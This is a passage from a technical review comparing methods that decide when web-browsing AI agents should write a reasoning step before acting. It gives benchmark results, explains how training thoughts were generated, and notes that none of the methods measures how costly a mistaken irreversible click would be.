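If c reaches a threshold, the software carries out the heads' choice. Otherwise, the model writes a command in the usual way. For example, if the heads give "click" a probability of 0.95 and one box a probability of 0.80, their confidence c is 0.76. The software would carry out their choice at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.9.

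With the 0.5 threshold, the heads raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's success on 174 WebArena tasks from 12.5% to 13.8% and an 8-billion-parameter agent's from 13.6% to 14.6%. Each gain is about two tasks and well within sampling error. The heads also cut the number of generated tokens by more than half, but these agents wrote no thoughts, so the drop was only from about seven tokens per step to three. The gains in success came entirely from the 47 tasks that resembled tasks in the training data. On the other 127, the smaller agent did slightly worse with the heads, and the larger one did equally well with or without them.

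Gan, Liang and colleagues also tested whether thoughts helped such an agent on MiniWoB++, a collection of 119 short exercises on simple web pages, such as entering a password. A 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 49.9% of the time when trained to write a thought before each action, and 53.9% when trained on the actions alone. The agent with thoughts also took nearly seven times as long per step. The 4.0-point loss is between 1.4 and 2.4 standard errors, depending on how independent the three training runs are.

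How the researchers produced the thoughts may explain the loss. For each demonstrated step, an untrained 8-billion-parameter model wrote four thoughts, each followed by an action. If one of the actions matched the demonstration, as happened for 57% of the steps, the researchers kept its thought. For the other 43%, they used a thought written with the correct action in view.

The second group probably contains most of the difficult steps, since the model had failed four times to choose the demonstrated action. Good reasoning would be most useful on these steps, but the agent learned from explanations written by a model that already knew the answer. Training on a stronger model's own complete thoughts clearly helped in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*. The MiniWoB++ result is therefore evidence against using explanations written with knowledge of the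 answer to teach an agent to think on simple tasks, not against thinking in general.

Decision heads save much more time when the agent normally writes thoughts. The researchers trained another agent to write them and added heads that could act alone when their confidence was high. The heads handled about two-thirds of the steps and cut the average time per step from 1.56 to 0.70 seconds, while success barely changed, from 51.0% to 51.5%. But thoughts didn't seem to help on these exercises, so it isn't surprising that the agent could skip most of them. Testing the heads on harder tasks, where thinking raises success, would be more informative.

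### What shows that a thought is needed?

The methods disagree about which steps deserve a thought because they look for different signs:

| Method | Sign that a thought is needed | What decides during a task |
|---|---|---|
| ARES | Lower effort doesn't reproduce an action from a successful run | A separate small model |
| RACE | Deleting the thought makes this action or a later one less likely | The trained agent |
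| AdaptThink | Skipping thoughts costs more in success than it earns in bonus | The trained agent |
| CogRouter | A deeper thought makes the action in a successful run more likely | The trained agent |
| Think tool | The model's own judgment | The untrained model |
| Decision heads | No action has a high enough probability | A fixed threshold |

Another sign that an agent should think is disagreement between several quick guesses. Cheng and colleagues tested DART, which drafts the next action several times without thinking and writes a thought only if the drafts differ. Without training, DART reduced Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning tokens on WebShop by 34%, and the success rate rose from 15.6% to 18.2%, a difference of about one standard error. The token count excludes the tokens used to write the drafts.

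The results also differ on how much reasoning an agent needs at the start of a task. The ARES router usually chose low effort there, while the CogRouter agent used its deepest level most often at the start and acted without reasoning at nearly 95% of final steps. In Agent-Omit, deleting the first thought hurt performance. RACE always keeps the first thought, so it provides no evidence on this question. The tasks may explain the difference. A WebShop agent must start by turning the whole request into a search, whereas a WebArena agent may only need to open the right section. Low effort in ARES also allows a short thought, which may be enough for a plan.

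An agent can be confident and wrong, so a confidence threshold that works on one set of websites can lower success on another. On recorded tasks from websites that weren't in the training data, the smaller agent's decision heads chose correctly at 68.6% of the steps where their confidence was at least 0.5, while the model would have got 60.3% of those steps right by writing its commands. On another dataset of multi-step web tasks, the heads got 67.3% right and the model 70.2%.

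ARES, RACE and CogRouter have a different limitation. They evaluate thoughts using successful runs, so they can identify thoughts that an agent didn't need, but not the places in failed runs where another thought would have helped. RACE and CogRouter also use failed attempts during reinforcement learning, but only the failure of the attempt as a whole. All three methods are therefore better suited to saving tokens than to solving tasks that the agent can't already do.

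None of the methods measures how much damage a mistake at a particular step would do. The ARES router is instructed to choose low effort only if the step is simple and "the risk is low", but its training labels depend only on whether the model can reproduce the action. A click on "Buy Now" is easy to predict once the agent has opened a product, so most of these methods would treat it as routine, even though on a real shopping site it may be the one click the agent can't undo.
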